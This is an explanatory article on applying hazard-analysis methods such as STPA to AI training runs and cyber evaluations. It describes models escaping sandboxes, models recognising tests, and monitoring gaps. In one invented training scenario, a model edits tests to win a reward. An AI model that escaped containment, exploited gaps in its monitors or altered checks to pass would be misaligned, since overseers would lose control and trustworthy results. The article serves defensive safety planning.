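# Hazard analysis for AI training runs and dangerous-capability evaluations

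## Training runs and capability tests as hazardous operations

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering that identifies, before an operation starts, how it could cause harm. Chemical engineers have done it formally since the 1960s, and the nuclear and aviation industries have their own traditions. Training runs and dangerous-capability evaluations of frontier models, the most capable AI models, call for similar treatment. A training run continuously adjusts a model on data or tasks, usually over weeks and on many machines. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as breaking into computers. Formal hazard analysis of either is still rare. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, examined how developers' published safety frameworks deal with hazards and found mentions of expert workshops, internal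 discussions and forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards.

### What happens in a training run

A frontier model is a network of simple processing units. Training changes its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection between units and determine what the model can do. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Some developers rent the chips from a computing provider, which then becomes a party to the run.

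Post-training follows, and much of it is now reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may reflect human raters' preferences or the result of an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Developers typically alternate between this training and tests until the results satisfy them, so training and evaluation overlap.

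Reinforcement learning deserves the closest look in a hazard analysis because the model acts during it, whereas in pre-training the model only processes data that people have collected. A model that practises programming, for example, writes code that the training system executes on real machines, sometimes with tools that can reach a network. Training also reinforces whatever behaviour earns a high score, so it can strengthen reward hacking, in which a model scores highly without achieving what its developers intended. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had counted reinforcement learning runs on its frontier models among its highest-risk work, since they can combine advanced capabilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. Even so, its monitoring did not cover every training run that used tools until it widened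 the coverage that summer.

Data workers prepare and label examples, researchers choose the tasks and rewards, engineers keep the machines running, and security staff control what a run can access. Some of the supervision is automated. Under the arrangement OpenAI described in August 2026, monitors inspect a model's activity and page the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If those teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Because a run of several weeks spans many shifts, the person who answers the page may not have set up the task or know which odd behaviour is normal for it.

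### What happens in a dangerous-capability evaluation

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno proposes that a capability becomes dangerous, rather than merely impressive, when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm." Evaluators therefore have to ask what a particular person or group could do with the model that they could not do before. Alignment tests instead check whether the model behaves as its developers and users intend, and a model that does so perfectly can still be dangerous if a criminal uses it.

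Two results from biology show how much a capability test's result depends on the choice of task. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. Testing whether people can write a protocol therefore cannot establish whether they can carry it out.

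In cybersecurity evaluations, the evaluator usually gives the task to an agent, a model equipped with tools that works through many steps on its own. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the agent has to find, for example, a protected piece of data. According to AISI's 2026 *Incident Report*, its testers switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the model could do. They also allowed internet access so that the agent could download tools as a human attacker would. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching anything outside it, but AISI's sandbox cut the agents off only from the institute's other systems, not from the internet. AISI described the open connection and the disabled filters as common practice in the field.

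Developers run many such tests themselves, but they also bring in government institutes such as AISI, research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, and contractors such as the security firm Irregular. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that these outside testers often have limited technical information and can only send the model queries and read its outputs. Testing time can also be short, as when AISI and Apollo had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When an outside tester uses its own environment, the developer supplies the model and the tester supplies the containment, and neither necessarily knows the full setup.

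### How either can do harm before release

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (METR, 2025) argues against treating AI models like cars, which makers crash-test before sale because the danger lies mostly in customers' use. Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as they exist, and employees can misuse a model that only they can access. A model might also pursue goals that nobody intended, which METR noted could happen during training itself. In one respect, training is harder to undo than release. Withdrawing a model from a public service ends misuse through that service, but stopping training still leaves the developer with weights worth stealing.

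In January 2025, the case for treating training runs and capability tests as hazardous operations rested mostly on reasoning about what could happen. By the summer of 2026, there were actual incidents. In the best known, according to OpenAI's technical report, the company's models bypassed their isolation during an internal evaluation and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

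There are three kinds of bad outcome. The most obvious is harm to people or companies with no part in the run, when a model damages their systems or takes their data.

A developer can also lose the model or control over it. Someone could steal the weights, or the model could operate beyond anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, based on evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for such an extreme loss of control. A model would need far less capability to exceed its limits until somebody notices.

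The remaining kind is a wrong result that misleads a later decision. Charnock and colleagues distinguish false negatives, where a test fails to reveal a dangerous capability, from false positives, where evaluators overestimate the danger. Either can come from too little time or access, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators struggling with the pace of development and soaring computing costs. The model can also contribute, since models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations. After a false negative, nothing has visibly failed, and the developer may release the model or train a larger one in the belief that it is safer than it is. An analyst who looked only for break-outs would miss this error, because a test can be securely contained and still give a wrong result.

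### Loss, hazard, cause and safeguard

Safety engineers use the words "loss", "hazard", "cause" and "safeguard" in narrow senses, which a garden with a swimming pool can illustrate. The loss is a small child drowning. The hazard is a state that makes the loss possible, in this case that a small child can get to the water while no adult is watching. Its causes might be a gate propped open for a delivery, or each parent believing the other was on watch. A safeguard is anything that blocks a cause or limits the harm, such as a self-closing gate, or a family rule that whoever stops watching must say so and wait for an answer.

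Leveson and Thomas (2018), in their handbook for practitioners, define a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the surroundings. A hazard can therefore occur without a loss, as it does on most afternoons, when no child wanders out. In their example of a nuclear plant, engineers cannot control the wind's direction but can prevent a release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard to work on.

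They also warn against listing causes as hazards. A family that lists "broken latch" as the hazard will fix the latch but overlook the misunderstanding between the parents. In a cyber evaluation, the loss could be a break-in at an uninvolved company, and the hazard could be that the model under test can reach outside systems while nobody able to stop it is watching. Possible causes include a wrong network setting and an evaluator's mistaken belief that a colleague has already closed the connection.

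### Four established methods applied to one event

Engineers had several methods of searching for causes long before anyone trained a frontier model. The methods' differences are easiest to see when each is applied to the same event, in this case someone leaving a test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI (2026) reported such an incident in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, in which a misconfiguration at Irregular had given models internet access that their instructions ruled out.

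**Fault tree analysis** starts from an unwanted event and works backwards. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes finding all the realistic ways the event can occur and drawing them as a tree of combined faults. For example, for a model to reach the internet would require an open route *and* a failure to notice it before the test. The open route would require a wrong firewall rule *or* a temporary permission that nobody withdrew.

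**Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)** works in the other direction, from the parts to the outcome. The analyst lists each component, the ways it can fail and the effects of each failure. One row would record that the firewall lets traffic through and the model gains a connection. Another would record that the traffic alarm doesn't go off and staff learn of the connection too late.

**HAZOP**, short for hazard and operability study, originated in work at the chemical company ICI in 1963, according to Rausand (2005). IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) is an international guide to the method. As the consultancy Primatech describes it, a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to the intended behaviour of each section of a plant, then brainstorms causes, consequences and existing safeguards for each deviation. If the intention is "no traffic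 leaves the test network", applying "more" gives "some traffic leaves", and the team must explain how that could happen.

A **bow-tie diagram** shows an event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Lines connect the causes and consequences to the event, and the analyst marks on each line the barrier that should interrupt it. If the event is "the test network has a route to the internet", a configuration check before the test starts would go on the left, and an automatic cut-off of unexpected traffic would go on the right.

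### Failed parts, and sound parts that combine badly

These methods usually direct the analyst to look for something that breaks or departs from its specification. Leveson and Thomas trace this habit to the way engineers have long handled complexity, which is to take a system apart, study the pieces, and combine the results. This works if each piece behaves the same alone as it does in the system, and if no feedback loops connect the pieces. They accept that these conditions held well enough for older electromechanical systems, but doubt that they hold for systems full of software and human decisions.

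Their best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. Its software had to shut down the descent engines when sensors in the legs detected touchdown. The legs vibrated when they unfolded during the descent, as engineers expected, and the sensors registered this as a touchdown. The software cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024) stresses in *STPA Introduction* that every component performed exactly as specified. An analyst checking each component for failures would therefore have found none.

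The connected test environment can arise in the same way. Suppose the network team opens a route to the internet because the evaluators asked for one to download tools. The evaluators switch off the model's filters, as their protocol requires. The security team monitors the company's customer-facing systems and has not been told to monitor tests. Everyone has done their job, yet a model built to attack computers has an unmonitored route to the internet. AISI's July 2026 test came close to this pattern. The internet access was deliberate and no agent broke out of the sandbox, but some agents acted against real people and organisations. Faults also contributed, since AISI found that some runs had misconfigured task prompts.

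The two families of methods differ less sharply than Leveson and Thomas suggest. NASA's definition of a fault includes human and software errors, and a HAZOP team can discuss a deviation whatever its origin. A good analyst can add "somebody opened the route on purpose" to a fault tree, but the method doesn't prompt them to, because a permission granted according to procedure does not look like a fault. Leveson and Thomas go further and claim that analysis by decomposition *cannot* identify such causes. They teach the alternative, and examples chosen after the event cannot establish so strong a claim. Side-by-side trials are better evidence.

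The alternative rests on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a general model of how accidents happen that Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed. STAMP treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, issues commands, called control actions, that change what another part of the system does. The controller uses feedback from that part to form a process model, which is its belief about the part's state, and bases its next command on that belief. The lander accident fits this scheme even though no part broke: a false touchdown signal (feedback) led to the false belief that the craft was on the ground (process model), so the controller shut off the engines (control action) before the craft had landed.

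Thomas lists four conditions for control, taken from the early systems theorist W. Ross Ashby: the controller needs a goal, a means of acting on the system, a way to observe its state, and a model of it. In the example above, the person in charge of the evaluation wants a contained test and has the authority to stop it, but she gets no report of outgoing traffic, so she goes on believing that the network is closed. The network is an unmonitored point, meaning that the process can change there without any responsible controller learning of it in time. If a colleague knew about the open route and went on leave without mentioning it, the fault lies in the handover, which is the transfer of responsibility together with the knowledge it requires. An analyst using STAMP can record both the unmonitored point and the faulty handover alongside the firewall.

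STAMP is a set of assumptions without a procedure, but two methods apply it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step method for identifying in advance how each command in a system could be unsafe. Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) is a method for investigating an accident that has already happened.

### Hazard analysis, risk estimation and the safety case

A hazard analysis identifies what could go wrong and how, and risk estimation adds how likely it is. The international standards summarised by Primatech (2017) often describe risk as a combination of an event's consequences and its likelihood. Some methods, such as fault tree analysis, serve both purposes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree handbook* (1981) covers how to evaluate fault trees with and without probabilities.

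Assigning probabilities to a fault tree gives an estimate of risk, but the estimate can be too low when a check is not independent of the fault it is meant to catch. Suppose, using invented figures, that three independent faults could each open a route to the internet, each with a 1 in 100 chance per test. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If the check before the start misses an open route one time in ten, the chance of an unnoticed connection is 0.03 × 0.1, or about 0.3%. But if the engineer who wrote the firewall rule also performs the check, the same misunderstanding may well spoil both. The miss rate then rises towards 100% and the chance of an unnoticed connection towards 3%, ten times the first estimate, even though the fault tree looks the same.

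Leveson and Thomas object to such figures on principle. They argue that software and people do not fail at random in the way probability calculations assume; a wrong firewall rule, for example, is wrong every time. They cite a manufacturer of aircraft batteries that estimated one kind of malfunction would occur once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Working without numbers also has drawbacks. According to NASA, an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from further quantitative work. It relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, then returned to fault trees and probabilities. AI training and testing have little operating history from which to estimate rates, so an analyst can defend a list of causes more easily than a percentage.

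A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an operation is safe enough in a stated setting. For a cyber evaluation, the main claim might be that no model under test can affect an outside system, with supporting claims about the firewall, the monitoring and the staff who can stop the test. A safety case can cover only known hazards, so if nobody has considered a network route that was opened on request, the argument will be wrong even if it reads well.

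Mylius concludes that a safety case cannot offer high assurance without a systematic search for hazards. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, given how hard it is to secure a model and to rule out that it is scheming against its developers. Mylius replies that a company that goes ahead without such a case still has to judge its risks, and will judge them better with a more complete list of what could go wrong.

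## How the analysis is done, worked on one evaluation and one training run

An analyst using STPA lists what could go wrong in four steps: the analyst states which losses and hazards matter, maps who commands whom, works out how each command could be unsafe, and explains what could cause each unsafe command. Leveson and Thomas teach these steps using an airliner's wheel brakes as the example. This section applies them to a weekend cyber evaluation and then, more briefly, to a training run. Both examples are invented, including their times and figures.

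In the evaluation, a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into a company's network. A contractor has built a simulated network of fictitious firms and hosts it on its own machines. The test runs from Friday at 18:00 to Monday at 08:00. The developer has switched off the model's misuse filters, and the plan is for the simulated network to have no internet connection. An evaluation lead is responsible for the test, and on-call engineers take turns watching it from home.

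The developer may already have analysed the hazards of offering the model to customers, but the evaluation needs its own analysis. Leveson and Thomas make this point about flight testing, where crews deliberately put abnormal stress on an aircraft or give it extreme commands, which can create hazards that would never arise in normal service. A cyber evaluation is similar because the developer has removed the filters and told the model to break into a system.

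### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

The people with a stake in the system have to name the losses before the analysis begins. In this case they name three:

- L-1: People or organisations outside the test suffer damage to their systems or lose data.
- L-2: The developer loses the model's weights, or loses control of the model.
- L-3: The developer bases a release or training decision on a wrong test result.

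The analyst then decides where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas advise including whatever its designers have some control over. The contractor's machines belong inside the system because the developer can specify in the contract how they should operate. Other companies' defences are outside it. If the analyst had included only the developer's own staff and machines, the analysis would have omitted the firewall between the model and the internet.

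Next, the analyst lists this system's hazards and inverts each one to get a constraint, a condition that must hold to prevent the hazard.

| Hazard | Possible losses | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: The model can act on systems outside the test network. | L-1, L-2 | The model must not be able to act on systems outside the test network. |
| H-2: The test is running and nobody able to stop it knows its current state. | L-1, L-2, L-3 | Whenever the test is running, somebody able to stop it must know its current state. |
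| H-3: The recorded result misstates what the model can do. | L-3 | The recorded result must match what the model can do. |

Some obvious candidate hazards do not belong in the table. "The misuse filters are off" describes a state the test needs, just as an airline needs its aircraft to be in flight. "The on-call engineer is asleep" is a possible cause of a hazard. "The network is unsafe" is circular, because the table is meant to define "unsafe". Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten.

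The analyst also writes constraints for the case where prevention fails. In this example, one would be that if the model acts on an outside system, somebody or something must detect this and stop the model before it does harm. This wording leaves open whether a person or a program should stop the model. Leveson and Thomas recommend leaving the solution open because a team that chooses one so early may overlook a better one. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) includes both preventive constraints and constraints for when prevention fails, written for a developer that uses AI coding agents internally.

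### Step 2: the control structure

A control structure is a diagram of who or what commands whom, and what information comes back. Commands point down and feedback points up. The table gives the same information for the weekend test.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation lead | Approves the start, requests network settings, accepts the result | The contractor's message that the environment is ready, and the final score |
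| On-call engineer | Pauses the run, hands over the watch | Pages from the monitor, and a screen showing whether the run is active |
| Contractor's engineer | Sets network access | The firewall's log of traffic entering and leaving the test network |
| Automated monitor | None (its pages to the engineer count as feedback) | A record of the model's commands |
| Scheduler, the program that runs jobs on the machines | Starts, stops and restarts the model | Whether the job is running |
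| Model under test | Runs commands on machines in the test network | The output of those commands |

The diagram shows the model as a controller, although the scheduler also controls it. Leveson and Thomas treat an aircraft's automation the same way, because it takes commands from the crew and gives commands to the brakes and engines. An arrow in the diagram doesn't mean that the recipient obeys. Even if the developer instructs the model to stay inside the test network, the analyst still has to consider what happens if it doesn't.

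Drawing the structure can expose a fault before any further analysis. In this test, the job requires someone who can both read the traffic log and pause the model. The contractor's engineer can read the log but cannot pause the model, and the on-call engineer can pause the model but does not receive the log.

A systematic way to find such gaps is to start from a responsibility and work back to the information it requires. The on-call engineer must stop the model if it leaves the test network, so she has to know whether traffic is leaving. The firewall log contains this information, but the firewall is an unmonitored point because no arrow runs from it to her or to the monitor that pages her.

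### Step 3: twenty prompts

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard because it is missing, wrong, mistimed, or applied for too long or too short a time. The analyst considers these four possibilities for each command in the control structure. For five commands from the weekend test, that makes twenty cases to consider.

| Command | Not given | Given wrongly | Too early, too late or out of order | Too long or too short |
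|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve start (lead) | Lead withholds approval from a test that is ready. *No hazard: discard.* | Lead approves while a route to the internet is open. [H-1] | Lead approves before an engineer has taken the watch. [H-2] | *No duration: discard.* |
| Set network access (contractor) | Contractor sets nothing, and the environment starts with an open connection by default. [H-1] | Contractor opens a connection when the plan requires none [H-1], or blocks a tool that the test needs [H-3]. | Contractor closes a connection only after the model has started. [H-1] | Contractor leaves a one-hour connection open all weekend. [H-1] |
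| Pause (on-call engineer) | Engineer does not pause while the model is acting on an outside system. [H-1] | Engineer pauses a contained run during an attempt, which the scoring program then counts as a failure. [H-3] | Engineer pauses after the model has had time to do harm. [H-1] | Engineer lifts the pause while the connection is still open. [H-1] |
| Hand over the watch (on-call engineer) | Engineer goes off duty without handing over. [H-2] | Engineer hands over to a colleague who has no means of pausing the run. [H-2] | Engineer hands over before telling the colleague what changed during the shift. [H-2] | *No duration: discard.* |
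| Accept result (lead) | Lead rejects a valid but alarming result and repeats the test until the score falls. [H-3] | Lead accepts a score from a run in which the model found the answers online. [H-3] | Lead accepts the score before anyone has checked the firewall log. [H-3] | *No duration: discard.* |

Sixteen prompts remain after the analyst discards four. Three of the discarded prompts ask about the duration of commands that take effect at a single moment and so have none. The fourth, withholding approval, only delays the test, and the developer did not list delay as a loss. The analyst keeps the prompt about rejecting a valid result because the lead might then repeat the test until the score is reassuring, and the analysis has to consider the worst case.

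For the same reason, an existing safeguard doesn't justify crossing out a prompt. A good firewall makes harm from an open connection less likely, but the developer still wouldn't want the lead to approve a start with the connection open. Leveson and Thomas keep such entries in the analysis so that the team can later judge whether the safeguard is adequate.

Each entry names the controller, the type of error, the command, the circumstances that make it unsafe, and the hazard. The circumstances must be the actual conditions. An entry such as "Engineer does not pause because she believes the model is contained" would mix the unsafe action with one of its causes, and the analyst might then stop looking for other causes.

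Leveson and Thomas say the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete. Even if they are right, the types cover only the ways a listed command can be unsafe. An analyst can still leave out a command or miss the circumstances that make it dangerous. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts using the same sources would plausibly produce different control structures and hazards. In their view, the methods still depend on these judgements but allow others to check them. For the weekend test, that is a good reason to have one of the contractor's engineers go through the table, since the developer's staff may not know every network setting.

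The analyst inverts each remaining entry to get a rule for a controller. Thomas writes timing rules in a standard form, in which a controller must give a command within a stated time of a stated event. The entry on the forgotten connection becomes "the contractor shall close any temporary connection within one hour of opening it". He uses the same form for software requirements and written procedures for people.

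### Step 4: how the unsafe commands come about

A loss scenario is the chain of causes by which an unsafe control action, or a sound command that is carried out badly, leads to a loss. To explain an unsafe control action, the analyst works backwards from the controller. Its equipment may have failed, its decision rule may be flawed, another controller may have given it a bad command, or its process model (its belief about what it controls) may be wrong. Leveson and Thomas list four ways this belief can go wrong: feedback is incorrect, the controller misreads or ignores correct feedback, feedback doesn't arrive when needed, or there is no feedback at all.

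They say the most common mistake at this stage is to list single factors, such as "sensor failure", without connecting them. For the weekend test, the list might be "monitoring gap, engineer error, poor handover". That would give the planner little to act on and wouldn't show how one factor leads to another.

#### A missing feedback path

One entry in the table is "engineer does not pause while the model is acting on an outside system". In one scenario that could lead to this, the developer's plan calls for a closed network, and the contractor takes "closed" to mean that nobody can browse the web. The contractor therefore lets the simulated firm's machines fetch software updates from outside, as a real firm's machines would.

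At 02:00 on Saturday, the model takes over one of those machines and installs a program that sends traffic out along the update route. The monitor reads only the model's own commands, and the program runs without further commands, so nothing new appears in the monitor's record. The firewall logs the traffic, but the contractor's staff will not read the log until Monday. The on-call engineer sees that the run is active and that she has received no pages, so she concludes that the model is contained and lets the run continue.

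The monitor, the firewall and the engineer have all done what the plan required, but the analyst must still explain why the log never reached the engineer. In one of their examples, Leveson and Thomas stop partway to note that the scenario is unfinished, because nobody can prevent a gap in feedback without knowing its cause. Here, the contract covered building and hosting the network and providing a report afterwards, and nobody had asked for live data.

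The simplest remedy is to keep a copy of the updates inside the test network and remove the route. The firewall log should also go to the monitor throughout the test, to check whether the network is closed.

The engineer also assumed that no pages meant no problem, but she would have received none if the monitor had stopped working. A similar problem contributed to the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany. Maintenance had disabled the air traffic controller's audible warning of a conflict between aircraft, and he did not know. Leveson and Thomas note that he could have adjusted his behaviour had he known. For the weekend test, the monitor should therefore send a regular signal that it is working, and the engineer should treat a missing signal as an alarm.

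#### A wrong belief held by a competent person

The same failure to pause can happen even when the feedback arrives. Suppose the firewall log now goes to the monitor. At 14:00 on Saturday, the monitor pages the engineer to report that the model is trying passwords on a server with the name of a small logistics firm. She has supervised twelve of these tests. The contractor fills its simulated networks with plausible company names, and in every earlier test such an alarm concerned a simulated server. She assumes this server is simulated too and closes the alarm after two minutes, but it belongs to a real firm.

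The engineer has plenty of experience, and it misled her. The name on the page could equally have belonged to a simulated firm or a real one, and she had learned from twelve tests which to expect. An investigator might write "human error" and recommend more training, but that would not address this cause.

Leveson and Thomas's story about a flight simulator at the University of Graz shows why the choice of explanation matters. The simulator's rudder pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. They broke because the simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop. Without that cue, pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. The best solution was to add the missing movement to the software, rather than blame the pilots, train them or buy stronger pedals.

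The equivalent change here is to check every address against the contractor's list of simulated machines and include the result in the page. The engineer would then read "not on the contractor's list" beside the firm's name. The planner can also require a pause whenever an alarm is about an unlisted address, whatever the engineer thinks of the name. This gives her less discretion, but the list is more reliable than her memory on this question.

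#### A handover that passes on responsibility without knowledge

The entry "engineer hands over before telling the colleague what changed during the shift" leads to another scenario. At 16:00 on Saturday, the contractor calls the day engineer because a tool is missing and he needs to open a connection for an hour to download it. She agrees and means to check at 17:00 that he has closed it, but two false alarms keep her busy. At 20:00 the on-call rota redirects all pages to the night engineer. In her note to him, she writes "quiet day, two false alarms" and doesn't mention the connection.

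The night engineer has read Friday's plan, so he believes the network is closed. At 23:00 the monitor pages him about outgoing traffic. He remembers the note and assumes this is a third false alarm. He has had full authority to stop the test since 20:00, but his colleague went home without telling him that the network was open.

The scenario resembles two industrial cases in the handbook. In the first, workers in an aircraft factory sometimes switched off the safety scanners on an automated vehicle to get a job done. If they forgot to switch them on again, the next person would drive the vehicle believing it would stop for obstacles. In the second, workers must cut the power to a machine and lock the switch before repairing it. Leveson and Thomas list several reasons a worker might not do this, including the belief that somebody else already has.

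In the factory, the team discussed having warning lights or a tone whenever the scanners were off, so that workers wouldn't have to rely on telling each other. The planner of the weekend test can similarly display every open connection on the engineers' screen, with the time it should close. For facts that no screen can show, the outgoing engineer goes through a fixed list covering network access, unresolved alarms and departures from the plan. The incoming engineer takes over only after repeating the list back. If he can't be reached, the outgoing engineer stays in charge.

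#### A sound command that fails on the way

The engineer's command may also be right but have no effect. Suppose she pauses the run and goes back to sleep. To keep work going through the weekend, the scheduler restarts anything that stops unexpectedly. It isn't programmed to distinguish a pause from a crash, so four minutes later the model is running again. Leveson and Thomas warn that controllers often assume an earlier command has worked, especially when they get no feedback to the contrary. The planner should therefore require the scheduler to leave a paused run alone and to confirm to the engineer that the model has stopped.

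When security matters, the analyst also asks how an adversary could forge, block or alter each piece of information. The adversary is an outsider in most industries, but in a cyber evaluation it could be the model under test, which is trying to take over machines and might reach one that stores the monitor's records. Those records should be kept on a machine that the model cannot reach.

### When a correct stop comes too late

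Even a correct pause can come too late. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) singles out wrong timing and wrong duration as potentially the hardest errors to overcome, because people and AI systems can act at such different speeds. Carlucci and colleagues likewise found that delays in monitoring and intervention can make an otherwise valid command ineffective. For a late stop, the analyst can express the problem as a condition:

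**detection + acknowledgement + decision + execution < time to harm**

Both sides start when the model first gains access to an outside system. Detection lasts until the monitor sends a page, and acknowledgement until the engineer responds. Decision is the time she then takes to work out what is happening and choose to pause. Execution lasts until the model has actually stopped. Suppose these take 10, 20, 15 and 1 minutes, and the model needs 30 minutes to do harm:

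10 + 20 + 15 + 1 = 46 minutes, against 30 available

The model stops 16 minutes too late, even though the monitor raises the alarm and the engineer makes the right decision. Speeding up either step would not be enough, since the total would still be 36 minutes with instant detection and 31 with an instant decision. An instant response to the page would cut the total to 26 minutes, but the developer would need somebody at a screen all weekend.

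Detection and execution together use 11 of the 30 minutes, so acknowledgement and decision must take less than 19, but they currently take 35. If the planner cannot guarantee that an engineer at home will respond and decide in under 19 minutes at three in the morning, the pause cannot depend on her. The requirement becomes: "The monitor shall detect traffic to an unlisted address within 10 minutes, and shall stop the run within 1 minute of detecting it, without waiting for a person." The total falls to 11 minutes, and the engineer decides only whether the run may resume.

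This changes the control structure, because the monitor can now give a command. The analyst must also ask the four questions about that command. The table already lists the danger that a pause during a contained run could count as a failed attempt and make the model look less capable than it is. The scoring program must therefore mark interrupted attempts, and the evaluators must repeat them or resume them from a saved state.

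The time to harm is the least reliable figure in the calculation. The four delays on the left can be measured in a rehearsal, but the 30 minutes is a guess about a model that nobody has tested yet. Since STPA is a worst-case method, the planner should use the shortest plausible time rather than the average. If that were less than 11 minutes, even the automatic pause would come too late, and the planner would have to rely on keeping the network closed. OpenAI allows its teams 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, which by itself would use up all the time available in this example.

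Meeting the condition also does not make the test safe, because the condition assumes that detection takes place and that the decision is right. In the scenario with the missing log, detection would have taken until Monday. The engineer who recognised the logistics firm's name responded and made the wrong decision within two minutes, well inside the limit.

### The same steps for a training run

Suppose a developer is using reinforcement learning to train a model to write software. The run lasts six weeks, and an automatic check rewards the model when its programs pass a set of tests. At 15:00 on Wednesday of the third week, a researcher notices that the model is taking too many steps and adds a bonus for finishing quickly. At 20:00 the day engineer hands over to the night engineer.

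The losses identified for the evaluation still apply, as does the hazard that the model can act on outside systems. Training adds the hazard that the run is reinforcing behaviour the developer does not want and no responsible person knows. The constraint is that such reinforcement must not continue unnoticed. The controllers now include the researcher, who sets the reward, and the training program, which adjusts the weights. The feedback is mainly the run's average score, with samples of the model's work for staff to read each morning at 09:00.

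Each of the four questions about the command "change the reward" identifies a way it can lead to this hazard. The researcher may know of a loophole and leave the reward as it is. Her change may open a new loophole. She may make a good change before anyone has adjusted the monitor to it. Or she may leave a setting in place for a week when she meant to try it for one night.

In the loss scenario, the bonus creates a loophole. The model learns to alter the tests because that is quicker than correcting its program, and the share of tests passed rises sharply. The rise triggers no alarm because the monitor checks only for a falling score, which until now was the sign of trouble. The researcher expected her change to improve the score, so she takes the rise as confirmation. The day engineer writes "reward updated, score up as expected" in the handover note. During the night, his colleague notices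 test files changing, assumes this is part of the update, and leaves the run alone.

Unlike the note in the evaluation, this one mentions the change. But it gives the researcher's conclusion without the reason for the change or what would show she was wrong. A more useful note would say that the model now earns a bonus for speed, that it might therefore take shortcuts, and that altered test files would be evidence of this.

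The timing condition needs a different right-hand side, because the developer can undo some of the damage by restoring a saved copy of the weights. Suppose the training program saves a copy every two hours and keeps the latest six. It saves one at 15:00, just before the change, and overwrites it at 03:00 on Thursday. The staff will not read the next samples until 09:00. Detection alone therefore takes 18 hours, but a clean copy exists for only 12, so when the staff discover the problem, every copy they have comes from after the change.

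The training program must therefore keep the copy saved before any reward change until somebody has read samples of the model's work under the new reward. The researcher must read a first set of these samples before the next handover, while the people who know why she made the change are still on duty. But a saved copy restores only the weights. If the model has damaged an outside system in the meantime, going back to Wednesday's weights will not repair it, so the run also needs a stop that meets the original condition.

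Leveson and Thomas observe that most accidents follow a change, and they want people to assess every planned change, including temporary ones, for its effect on safety. That would include the bonus, even if a developer considers it too minor to need a new analysis. They recognise that staff often skip such assessments, and advise finding out why. If the procedure is too onerous, it may need to change. A full analysis each time would be unworkable for a research team that adjusts settings every day. A short check of the scenarios that depend on the reward is more realistic.

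### What the planner receives

The planner needs instructions that people can follow even outside working hours, so each requirement has an owner and a condition under which the run must stop or may not start. The table shows some of the requirements from the two examples.

| Requirement | Reason for it | Owner | Stop, or do not start, if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firewall log reaches the monitor throughout the test. | The engineer could not learn of outgoing traffic. | Contractor's engineer | No log data arrives for five minutes. |
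| Every page states whether the address is on the contractor's list. | An experienced engineer mistook a real firm for a simulated one. | Evaluation lead | The list is missing or out of date. |
| The incoming engineer repeats back the state of the test before taking over. | The night engineer did not know about the open connection. | Outgoing engineer | Nobody has accepted the watch. |
| The monitor stops the run within one minute of detecting traffic to an unlisted address. | A pause through the engineer took 46 minutes. | Engineer in charge of the monitor | The automatic stop fails its rehearsal. |
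| The copy from before a reward change survives until someone has reviewed the new behaviour. | The only clean copy disappeared after 12 hours. | Researcher making the change | No such copy exists. |

In the actual plan, the owner column should contain people's names because, as Leveson and Thomas write, "If everyone is responsible for safety, then nobody is." The owner must also have the authority to carry out the requirement. The contractor's engineer can send the firewall log only if the contract allows the developer to receive it, so somebody has to settle that before Friday.

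Thomas stresses that the analyst should be able to trace every recommendation to the scenario that produced it, and from there to a hazard and a loss. This helps when somebody later wants to drop a requirement. For example, an engineer who finds the repeated list tedious can look up the connection that stayed open, then either accept the list or propose another way to deal with the same problem.

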